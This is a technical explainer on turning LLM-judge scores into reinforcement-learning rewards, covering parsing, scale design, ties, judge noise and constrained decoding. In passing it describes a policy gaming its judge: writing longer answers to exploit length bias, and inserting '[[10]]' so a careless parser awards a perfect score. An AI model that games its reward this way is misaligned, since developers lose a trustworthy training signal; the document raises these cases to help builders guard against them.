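# Integer scores from LLM judges: parsing, retries, and the effect of judge noise on reinforcement learning

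## How a judge's score becomes a reward

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade another model's output. Developers first built such judges to compare finished chatbots, and now also use them to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model, called the policy, produces responses, receives a number, called the reward, for each one, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that earned high rewards. Before a judge's verdict can be used as a reward, a program has to extract a valid number from the text the judge produces, and that number has to depend more on the quality of the response than on chance.

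OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a training cycle in which the platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a grader, and updates the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The example throughout is a simple version of this cycle, in which the policy (the model being trained) answers each prompt eight times and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

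### Why use a judge

Some tasks do not need an LLM judge. In mathematics and coding, a program can often compare the final number with the known answer or run the code against tests, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) credits recent gains in both fields to such deterministic checks. Open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a rule-based grader for open-ended questions is extremely hard to write, and that older metrics, which count the overlap between a response and a reference text, do not work for them either. People can grade the responses, but they are slow and too expensive for most training runs.

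That paper coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The same year, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 fill in a form with scores for qualities such as coherence. Its scores for summaries had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings (1 would mean an identical ordering). The models in both papers are now several generations old, so their error rates are mostly of historical interest.

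Training on feedback from a language model goes back at least to 2022, the date of the earliest such work cited in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). At the time, the reward usually came from a learned reward model, a network that developers train on pairs of responses labeled to show which is better, and that always outputs a single number. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) pointed out that such a model can go stale as the policy changes, and tried a simpler method that doesn't require training a reward model: prompt an off-the-shelf LLM to rate each response from 1 to 10, rescale the result, and use it directly as the reward. The method averaged the scores from 1 to 10, weighting each by the probability the LLM gave it, so it always produced a number. Reading the score from the judge's written reply instead doesn't guarantee one.

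### Scoring one response or choosing between two

The two main forms of judging are pointwise scoring, where the judge grades a single response by itself, and pairwise choice, where it picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), pairwise choices estimate how often the judge prefers one model to another, while pointwise scores estimate how good a single model is.

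Pairwise comparison has an advantage over scoring answers one at a time, which Zheng and colleagues warned may miss subtle differences between two answers. They also warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. But pairwise verdicts can depend on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 with the default prompt gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and the other two judges they tested were less consistent.

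The more practical difficulty with pairwise comparison is that common reinforcement learning algorithms need one number per response. Pointwise scoring of eight responses takes eight calls, while comparing every pair takes 28 and produces only wins and losses. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns these into rewards by counting how many other responses each response beats. It also has to repair cycles, in which the judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A. To use fewer calls for larger groups, it instead compares each response with a few fixed reference responses.

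Wang and colleagues found that a policy trained on rewards built from rankings scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of open-ended chat, compared with 35.8% when the reward was the probability that the judge preferred a response to a reference response. That comparison did not include integer grades, so it doesn't show how much worse a 1 to 10 score would do than ranking. They also state that a better response should get a higher reward, and that the gap between two rewards should reflect the gap in quality. A 1 to 10 score fails the first requirement whenever two responses of unequal quality get the same score.

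### The path of one score

Suppose the policy has written a response that the judge will grade 7. The score goes through nine steps to become an update to the policy's weights, and each step can fail in its own way.

1. A program fills a prompt template with the user's question, the response and the grading instructions. The template of Zheng and colleagues tells the judge to explain itself briefly and then to write a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets. The wording can move the grades: *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that adding one example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of other, unrelated responses.

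2. The judge generates its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Because each token is usually a random draw, a second call may end in a different number. *Grad2Reward* (2026) writes this into its definition of the reward, which contains a draw from the judge's output distribution, in that case a true-or-false verdict on a single criterion.

3. A parser searches the reply for the score. If it cannot extract a valid one, the result is a parse failure.

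4. The program checks that the number lies on the scale. Without this check, a judge that slips into percentages and writes 85 would swamp the other seven scores.

5. The program stores the integer 7. Responses of different quality may receive the same integer, and asking for decimals may not help: Liu and colleagues found that their models usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt explicitly requested decimals.

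6. The training code rescales the score. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 maps the scale onto the range from 0 to 1 and turns the 7 into 0.67. A linear map onto the range from −1 to 1, which *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used, turns it into 0.33. Mixing up the two conventions changes how much the judge counts beside other sources of reward.

7. The code assembles the final reward. In OpenAI's worked example, half comes from an exact check of one field and half from a model's score for the written explanation. If one part varies much more than the other, it will dominate the comparison whatever the nominal weights.

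8. The algorithm compares the reward with those of the other seven responses, which gives the advantage. If the judge gives all eight the same score, it adds no ranking within the group, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows in a short proof.

9. The optimiser changes the policy's weights. An error that has survived this far makes the wrong response more likely.

### From reward to update

The last two steps need some mathematics. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. Training tries to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward over the responses that the policy produces. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the direction in which the weights should move, known as the policy gradient:

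$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

To apply this formula, the training code samples a response, finds the small change in the weights that would make that response more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and averages over many samples. The judge enters the formula only as the number $R$. The training code therefore never has to differentiate through the judge, so a model that returns only text can supply the reward. For the same reason, an accidental 8 affects the weights exactly as a deserved 8 would.

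Raw scores from 1 to 10 work poorly as weights because they are all positive, so training pushes up the probability of every sampled response, even the worst. Better responses get a stronger push, so the average over many samples still favors them, but individual updates are erratic. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, the reward that the policy typically earns on that prompt. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged and, if well chosen, makes individual updates less variable. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse the response did than usual.

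Earlier methods estimated the baseline with a second network, the critic, which for language models has to be about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the critic and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of this group serves as the baseline. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

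where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

Suppose the judge gives the eight responses the scores 7, 7, 7, 8, 7, 6, 7 and 7. The mean is 7. Only the 8 and the 6 differ from it, each by one point, so the squared deviations add up to 2. Dividing by 8 gives a variance of 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
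| Score | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Score minus mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

(Code that divides by 7 instead, as the usual formula for a sample does, gives a standard deviation of 0.53 and advantages of about ±1.87.)

GRPO applies a response's advantage to every one of its tokens. The update therefore makes every token of the fourth response more likely in its context, including those in weak sentences, and every token of the sixth less likely. The six responses with advantage 0 contribute nothing to the reward part of the update. Clipping limits the change by removing any gain from moving a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, and a separate penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference model.

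The formula also discards the level and the scale of the scores. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2 and 2 would give the same advantages, and so would multiplying every score by ten. When the judge is the only source of reward, the rescaling in step 6 therefore has almost no effect. It has a small one because implementations commonly add a constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are equal. Dividing by the standard deviation also turns a one-point difference in a group that otherwise agrees into a large advantage. Each advantage depends on the scores of all eight responses. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that one wrong reward distorts the advantages of the whole group, because it changes the mean and the standard deviation.

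### Quality, bias and noise

Whether the 8 in this group deserves its advantage depends on where the extra point came from. A simple model splits each observed score into three parts:

$$S_{ik} = q_i + b_i + e_{ik}$$

Here $S_{ik}$ is the score that response $i$ receives on the judge's $k$-th attempt at grading it, and $q_i$ is the response's true quality on the judge's scale. The term $b_i$ is judge bias, the error that remains after averaging many scores from the same judge for the same response. The term $e_{ik}$ is judge noise, which varies between attempts and averages to zero. If a response deserves a 6, the judge's average over many attempts is 7.2, and one attempt returns an 8, then the bias is 1.2 and the noise on that attempt is 0.8.

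*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) also separates evaluator bias from the random noise of text generation, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) distinguishes systematic distortion from sampling noise centred on zero. The two errors need different tests. Sending the same response to the judge repeatedly measures the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) did this 50 times per response and found that repeated scores on the same question had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Noise of that size could produce the eight scores in the table from eight equally good responses.

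Scoring a response repeatedly can't reveal the judge's bias, because the judge makes the same error each time. Measuring bias requires an outside standard, usually human grades, and that standard is sometimes unreliable. In the data Liu and colleagues used to compare summaries by people and by GPT-3.5, the human annotators barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 means chance-level agreement). For responses like these, $q_i$ is mostly a convenient assumption, since nobody can look up its value.

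A judge that scores every response in a group two points too high doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because the group mean also rises by two points, unless scores reach the top of the scale. Bias that differs between responses to the same prompt does change them. If a judge rewards length, for example, the policy can get a higher advantage by writing more, and averaging won't correct this. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* shows how a small uneven bias can hide an improvement, using a calculation that compares two versions of a system on a pass-or-fail test. The new version is truly 2 percentage points better, but if the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a correct answer when it comes from that version, the measured difference is −0.25 points, a slight decline.

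When the judge's reply stops before the number, or a call fails, there is no $S_{ik}$ to split into parts, so a missing score belongs to neither category. It is also not, by itself, evidence that the response was bad. If the program fills it in with a 1, the advantage formula uses that 1 like any other score, and the policy learns to avoid a response that the judge never scored.

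## Choosing the scale and wording the scoring prompt

The judge in the running example gives each response one overall score from 1 to 10. A developer could instead ask for true or false, a number from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, or a separate verdict on each of several criteria. The prompt can also describe what individual scores mean and ask for an explanation before or after the score.

On a scale with few possible scores, many responses tie, and the update treats tied responses alike whatever their quality. Adding more scores makes ties rare, but a judge that cannot reliably distinguish a 71 from a 74 will rank some responses by chance.

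### Ties and saturation

The tie rate is the share of response pairs within a group that receive the same reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight responses, of which six receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. Eight responses form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. The six responses at 0.8 form 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. The scores in the earlier table (six 7s, an 8 and a 6) have the same tie rate.

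Unlike a group of eight equal rewards, this one still trains the policy. Its mean is 0.675 and its standard deviation is about 0.263, so the advantages are +0.47 for each of the six tied responses, −0.28 for the response at 0.6 and −2.56 for the response at 0. The update mostly pushes the policy away from the worst response. It reinforces the six tied responses equally, even if one of them is clearly the best.

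The number of scores on offer matters less than how often the judge uses each of them. Suppose that a judge gives score $k$ with probability $p_k$, independently for each response to a prompt. Then

$$P(\text{two responses tie}) = \sum_k p_k^2, \qquad P(\text{all eight tie}) = \sum_k p_k^8$$

| How the judge uses the scale | Pairs that tie | Groups of eight with no differences |
|---|---|---|
| True/false, half of the verdicts true | 50% | 0.8% |
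| True/false, 90% true | 82% | 43% |
| 1 to 5, with 70% of scores at 4 and 15% each at 3 and 5 | 54% | 6% |
| 1 to 10, all scores equally common | 10% | almost none |

A wide scale therefore doesn't help if the judge keeps returning the same number. In one experiment in *Correct Is Not Enough*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded reasoning from 0 to 10 and could use decimals. Of 600 logged samples, 573 received the maximum score. If those 573 were spread randomly across the samples, about 69% of groups of eight would contain only maximum scores, and the share would be higher if they clustered on certain prompts.

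The reward in that experiment also included the results of running code, so training could continue without much signal from the judge. The resulting system solved 51.5% of the coding problems, slightly fewer than the 52.3% solved when test results were the only reward. Replacing the judge with a reward model trained to separate sound from flawed reasoning raised the figure to 54.9%. The judge's prompt explained only the two ends of the scale, which may have contributed to the saturation, though the researchers didn't test other wordings.

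### Scale width and human ratings

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues for finer scales. The paper measures how often a judge's scores contradict its pairwise choices, such as when the judge gives two responses a 4 each but prefers one of them in a direct comparison. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, using a finer scale and averaging the scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, cut the share of contradictory pairs from 23.3% to 14.9%. Part of this improvement is built into the measure, because a tied score counts as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and a finer scale produces fewer ties.

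Agreement between judges, by contrast, favors a shorter scale. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use long-term memories, tested scales with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples, scored by three judge models. Exact agreement was highest on the 5-point scale. Judges with fewer options will agree more often by chance, but the 5-point scale also had the lowest variance between judges after adjustment for the width of the scale. Thirty samples are too few to establish which scale is best, and agreement between judges doesn't show that their scores are right.

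*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with human ratings. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the human scores and the LLM scores separately, then compared the two averages using an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), where 1 means perfect agreement.

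| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Open-ended chat (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0 to 10 scale did worst overall and for five of the six judges individually. But it did best on MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to the requests that need a judge, such as writing a travel blog. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so neither result is firm.

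The study is also weak evidence against using a 1 to 10 scale in GRPO. It let raters give fractions, so it compared numerical ranges rather than sets of integers. The students agreed with each other slightly less on 0 to 10 than on the other scales, which may account for some of the drop. The ICC it used also penalises a uniform offset in the scores, which has no effect in GRPO. GRPO needs a correct ranking of several responses to one prompt, which the study did not measure.

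Li and colleagues also checked how consistently each judge scored the same responses when the scale changed. The average ICC between a judge's scores on the three scales was 0.949 on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, but 0.740 on MT-Bench, which uses open-ended responses. So for open-ended responses, changing the scale alters some of the judgments themselves, and a developer cannot convert scores from one scale to another by multiplying.

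Even with the same number of points, shifting a scale's numbers can change how well a judge's scores agree with human ratings. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had models rate the coherence of news summaries on five-point scales numbered 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. The rank correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's scores and human ratings was 0.38, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.43 respectively. Qwen2.5-14B's correlation was highest on 1 to 5 (0.47) and lowest on 2 to 6 (0.31).

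The cause seems to be that models are biased toward particular numbers. On the 2 to 6 scale, the Llama models tended to answer 4, while the smaller Qwen models tended to answer 2. Fujinuma reduced this score-range bias by subtracting a weighted share of a smaller model's log-probabilities from the judge's, since models from the same family are biased toward similar numbers. This raised the correlation for Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over the four ranges, from 0.392 to 0.438. The method requires access to both models' token probabilities. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the bias may be weaker in a large current judge. A developer who moves from 1–10 to 0–9 should still repeat any validation.

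### Anchors and wording

An anchor is a description or example that tells the judge what a certain score means. Without anchors, the judge has to decide whether a competent but dull response deserves a 6 or an 8, and it may score nearly everything within the same narrow band. *Taming Variability* (2025) includes three graded examples (one low, one middling and one high) in a 0 to 100 prompt to reduce this clustering. Examples also carry a risk, given the earlier finding that a single 4-point example can shift the scores of unrelated responses.

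Written descriptions are the usual alternative. A 1 to 5 scale is short enough for the prompt to describe every score, as the template in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* does. With a 0 to 100 scale, the prompt can describe only some of the scores. Zhang and colleagues describe six (0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100) and tell the judge to use the full range and to interpolate. A 75, for example, means the response meets most of the important requirements but has at least one notable weakness.

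They used this prompt to select the best of several responses to the same question, without any training. In all 32 comparisons, the judge's choice beat a single response from the same model. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. Judges can therefore use an anchored 0 to 100 scale to rank responses to one prompt, which GRPO also requires. The experiment didn't include an unanchored prompt or a coarser scale, so it doesn't show how much the anchors or the width of the scale contributed.

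The order of the descriptions has a smaller effect. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listing them from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 on BiGGen Bench raised the rank correlation with human scores by 0.004 to 0.031 for all five judges. On the FLASK benchmark, the correlation rose for three judges and fell for two. Replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals also raised some correlations and lowered others, usually by a few hundredths.

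Small judges can be more sensitive to the order of the list. For Qwen3-8B on the 320 responses of Vicuna Bench, reversing the list lowered the correlation with GPT-4.1's scores from 0.66 to 0.55, and a random order lowered it to 0.51. No order is best everywhere, so it makes sense to choose one and keep it fixed throughout a training run.

### One overall score or one per criterion

A single overall score takes one call per response, but the judge has to weigh accuracy, completeness and style against each other in its head, so to speak, and may do so differently each time. The alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. The judge returns a verdict $z_k$ on each criterion, 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and the program computes the reward:

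$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and this weight is negative for undesirable behavior. If the judge rates each criterion from 0 to 10, the rating divided by 10 replaces $z_k$. Ten equally weighted true/false criteria can produce 11 different rewards, as many as a 0 to 10 scale, but the judge only has to decide whether each criterion is true or false.

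Human graders and LLMs can agree closely on such narrow questions. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that AI agents display, scores each criterion on a scale up to 2. Graders must record evidence for every score and choose the lower defensible score when in doubt. Three psychologists scored 100 agent transcripts without seeing the LLM judge's scores. Across 1,080 criterion scores, the humans and the judge agreed exactly 91.8% of the time. Agreement is easier on such a short scale, and this figure is weak evidence of how well the total ranks similar responses.

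Adding up points also reintroduces ties. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that two responses with the same total get the same reward, even if they meet entirely different criteria. A criterion on which all responses score nearly alike has little influence on their ranking, whatever its nominal weight.

To counter the second problem, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) stretches each criterion's scores within the group before adding them. A threshold stops this from giving full credit to the least bad response when every response in the group fails an essential criterion. Stretching cannot separate equal scores. It would also be pointless for the running example's single score, because GRPO already divides by the group's standard deviation.

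### Effects on the trained policy

Most of the evidence so far concerns the scores themselves, but Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on them, using GRPO with eight responses per question, as in the running example. The policies were two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, trained on either medical or scientific questions. Each question had its own weighted criteria, and the judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on two medical and two scientific test sets. Two policies, two judges and four test sets give 16 comparisons for each design choice.

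By default, the judge considered one criterion per call, wrote an explanation and then answered true or false. Policies trained on 0 to 10 ratings instead had the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That lead is small, since a fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. The difference exceeded the larger of the two standard deviations across repeated runs in only five comparisons, four of which favored ratings. Ratings did better in seven of the eight comparisons with the larger judge, but in only three of the eight with the smaller judge.

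The researchers also varied the position of the explanation. An explanation written first becomes part of the text from which the judge generates its score, so it can act as reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then give a verdict that matches it. Asking for the true/false verdict before the explanation gave the best or joint best average in 12 of 16 comparisons with the default and with a verdict without an explanation.

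This result also depends on the judge. With the smaller judge, putting the verdict first was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons, and in six of them it beat the default by more than either standard deviation. With GPT-OSS-20B, only one difference from the default was that large, and it favored explaining first.

The comparison of scales has a flaw that these results help to correct. The template for 0 to 10 ratings lists the score before the explanation, while the true/false default has the explanation first, so the researchers changed the order along with the scale. The figures for Qwen3-1.7B show all three formats (average test score ± standard deviation between runs):

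| Judge and format | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B: explanation, then true/false | 0.260 ± 0.005 | 0.313 ± 0.008 | 0.558 ± 0.006 | 0.516 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-3B: true/false, then explanation | 0.261 ± 0.010 | 0.324 ± 0.003 | 0.572 ± 0.006 | 0.528 ± 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-3B: 0 to 10, then explanation | 0.252 ± 0.008 | 0.315 ± 0.004 | 0.555 ± 0.013 | 0.505 ± 0.002 |
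| GPT-OSS-20B: explanation, then true/false | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.321 ± 0.004 | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.522 ± 0.007 |
| GPT-OSS-20B: true/false, then explanation | 0.261 ± 0.005 | 0.325 ± 0.002 | 0.571 ± 0.014 | 0.521 ± 0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-20B: 0 to 10, then explanation | 0.269 ± 0.003 | 0.326 ± 0.005 | 0.589 ± 0.014 | 0.520 ± 0.011 |

The judges differ more sharply in which format works better when both formats put the verdict first. Across both policies, true/false beats 0 to 10 in all eight comparisons with the smaller judge, while 0 to 10 wins seven of eight with the larger one. Some of these gaps are tiny, but the pattern fits the trade-off, in which a finer scale helps if the judge is good enough to use it.

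Another test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge. Using ratings and putting the verdict first each beat the default on three of four test sets. On the fourth, putting the verdict first lowered the score from 0.533 to 0.498, a larger change than its three gains combined. These scores come from the best checkpoint on each set and are reported without standard deviations.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call may be too expensive. Judging ten criteria separately for eight responses takes 80 calls, while judging all ten together takes eight. In the main experiments, separate calls produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. Batching the criteria hurt the smaller judge most. It made that judge more lenient, especially on criteria early and midway through the list, and in one setting it raised the tie rate from 26% to 64%.

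More accurate judgments did not always produce better policies. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true/false verdicts in all four settings, even though switching to ratings usually improved the policies. The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because a rating that is off by one point gets 90% credit, while a wrong true/false verdict gets none. Still, a judge that is slightly less accurate on each criterion can be more useful in training if it separates responses that would otherwise tie. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

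Fewer ties don't guarantee a better policy either. GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers with a true/false verdict and no explanation. Over the first 80 training steps of one run, 69% of pairs tied and 39% of groups had no differences, compared with 35% and 6% under the default. The trained policies still scored almost the same, at 0.262 against 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 against 0.321 on RaR-Medicine. A high tie rate shows that many comparisons are wasted, but only a training run can show whether that hurts the policy.

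## Making the judge return a valid integer

If the parser finds no number in the judge's reply, the developer can at least count the missing score. But the parser can also pick the wrong number, such as the 10 in "out of 10", which looks the same as a real top score when the advantage is computed.

A developer can ask for the score in the prompt and search the reply for it, or request JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. For stricter control, the developer can enforce a schema while the judge generates its reply, or force the judge to call a tool. A second model can extract the score from a free-text reply.

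### Searching the reply for a number

The simplest parser uses a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to find. The developer could match the first whole number in the reply, the last whole number, or the first digit from 1 to 9.

| Judge's reply | Score meant | First number | Last number | First digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8/10" | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| "Score: 10" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
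| "A 5 means mostly correct. This deserves an 8." | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| "An 8. One more source would have made it a 9." | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| "I found 3 errors, so 6 out of 10." | 6 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| "7.5" | none valid | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Each pattern fails on some replies, and a range check catches none of the errors because every number in the table is between 1 and 10. In a group of eight responses, one error can determine the whole update. If the judge gives all eight a 7 but writes one score as "7/10", the last-number pattern records seven 7s and a 10. The response recorded as a 10 then gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38.

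A distinctive wrapper makes such errors rarer. If the judge puts its score in double square brackets, as Zheng and colleagues asked theirs to do, the parser can use the pattern `\[\[(10|[1-9])\]\]`, which accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 10. The program should also require exactly one match and record a parse failure otherwise. If it takes the first match instead, a response that contains `[[10]]` can earn a perfect score when the judge quotes it before giving its own score, and training would then reinforce including `[[10]]` in responses.

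How often a judge follows the requested format depends heavily on the model. Fujinuma's prompt told each judge to return only a rating. On all four five-point scales, the program could read every reply from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It found no number in 17% to 24% of the replies from Llama-3.2-3B. About 98% of the replies from Qwen2.5-3B were invalid, nearly all because the program found no number in them. On the 3 to 7 scale, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's scores were below 3, perhaps because the model reverted to a more familiar scale.

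Fujinuma recorded unreadable replies as the lowest score, and the correlation between Qwen2.5-3B's coherence scores and human ratings was close to zero. The program had obtained almost no judgments from the model, so the low correlation is little evidence that the model can't assess summaries. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on true/false verdicts from the same model, which was their smaller judge, so the failure probably depends on the prompt and the parser as well as the model.

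### From JSON mode to a schema

JSON mode, an option in some APIs, guarantees that the reply is valid JSON. It doesn't control what the JSON contains. As OpenAI warns, the reply need not match any particular schema. The judge could return any of these:

- `{"rating": 8}`, where the program expects a field named `score`
- `{"score": "8"}`, where the 8 is text and not a number
- `{"score": 85}`, which is off the scale

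In JSON mode, the model may generate whitespace until it reaches the token limit if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. To help prevent this, OpenAI's API returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear in the context.

A schema specifies the fields, their types and their permitted values. For the running example, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "explanation": {
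      "type": "string",
      "description": "Two or three sentences on the main strengths and weaknesses."
    },
    "score": {
      "type": "integer",
      "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10],
      "description": "Overall quality, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best)."
    }
  },
  "required": ["explanation", "score"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` keyword lists the permitted scores, `required` makes both fields mandatory, and setting `additionalProperties` to false rules out other fields. If the developer only pastes the schema into the prompt, the judge can still return output that violates it. Constrained decoding enforces the schema during generation.

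### Constrained decoding, token by token

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, the program finds the tokens that could still lead to a reply that fits the schema, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It then selects the next token from those that remain.

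Suppose the judge has written its explanation and reached the score field, and that its tokenizer splits numbers into digits. The permitted next tokens depend on what the judge has written so far:

| Score field so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A digit from 1 to 9 |
| 1 | 0, or the end of the number |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | The end of the number |
| 10 | The end of the number |

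The judge ends the number by generating whatever comes next in the JSON, which here is the closing brace. After a 7 it has no choice. After a 1 it has to choose between closing the object, for a score of 1, and adding a 0, for a score of 10. The two ends of the scale therefore share their first digit, and the second step decides between them. (Some tokenizers have a single token for "10", in which case the judge can pick it at the first step.)

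The program needs a fast way to look up the permitted tokens. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, compared two open-source tools. Outlines converts the schema into a finite-state machine, essentially a larger version of the table above. XGrammar compiles a grammar and stores the permitted tokens as a bitmask. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to compile a schema and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to compile, depending on the model, and slowed generation by 9% to 13% for four of the five models. A training run uses one schema for millions of scores, so compilation time hardly matters if the program reuses the compiled schema.

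### How masking shifts the scores

Within a single step, masking preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens. Suppose the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.45, 8 a probability of 0.30, the word "seven" 0.15 and a quotation mark 0.10. After masking, 7 has 0.60 and 8 has 0.40, the same ratio as before.

Over several steps, the ratios can change. Write $s$ for the text so far, $A(s)$ for the set of permitted tokens and $p(t \mid s)$ for the model's original probability of token $t$. Masking gives a permitted token the new probability

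$$\tilde p(t \mid s) = \frac{p(t \mid s)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u \mid s)$$

$Z(s)$ is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. The probability of a complete reply $y$ is then its original probability divided by the product of the $Z$ values along its path:

$$\tilde P(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t Z(y_{<t})}$$

Sampling without the mask and redrawing until the reply is valid would instead divide every valid reply's probability by the same number, the total probability of a valid reply. The two methods give the same distribution only if the product of $Z$ values is the same for every valid reply. Otherwise, masking favors replies that pass through steps where most of the probability was on forbidden tokens.

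Masking can change the score a lot when the judge starts with a 1. Suppose a judge is scoring a poor response. Half the time it uses the scale from 1 to 10 and writes 2. The other half, it uses percentages and starts with a 1, which it would follow with a 5 in 90% of cases, a 0 in 6% and the end of the number in 4%. Masking forbids the 5, so in those cases the judge returns 10 with 60% probability and 1 with 40%.

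| Score | Unrestricted | Discard invalid replies and redraw | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.6% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 90.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 3% | 5.5% | 30% |
| 15 (invalid) | 45% | – | – |
| Average of valid scores | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

With masking, a response that the judge would rate as poor gets a perfect 10 almost a third of the time, and the output shows no sign of the error. The example is deliberately extreme. A judge that uses the scale correctly puts almost no probability on a 5 after a 1, so masking changes very little.

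Decimals cause a smaller shift, because the constraint rounds them down. If the judge is about to write 7.9, masking blocks the decimal point and the score becomes 7. To see whether either problem occurs, a developer can have the judge grade a few hundred responses without the constraint and count the scores that aren't integers on the scale. Stating the range in both the prompt and the field's description should make such scores rarer.

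A 0 to 9 scale avoids the choice after the 1, because no permitted score begins with another. But Fujinuma showed with shifted scales that changing the numbers can change how well a judge agrees with people. The shared first digit also complicates methods that read the score from the judge's token probabilities.

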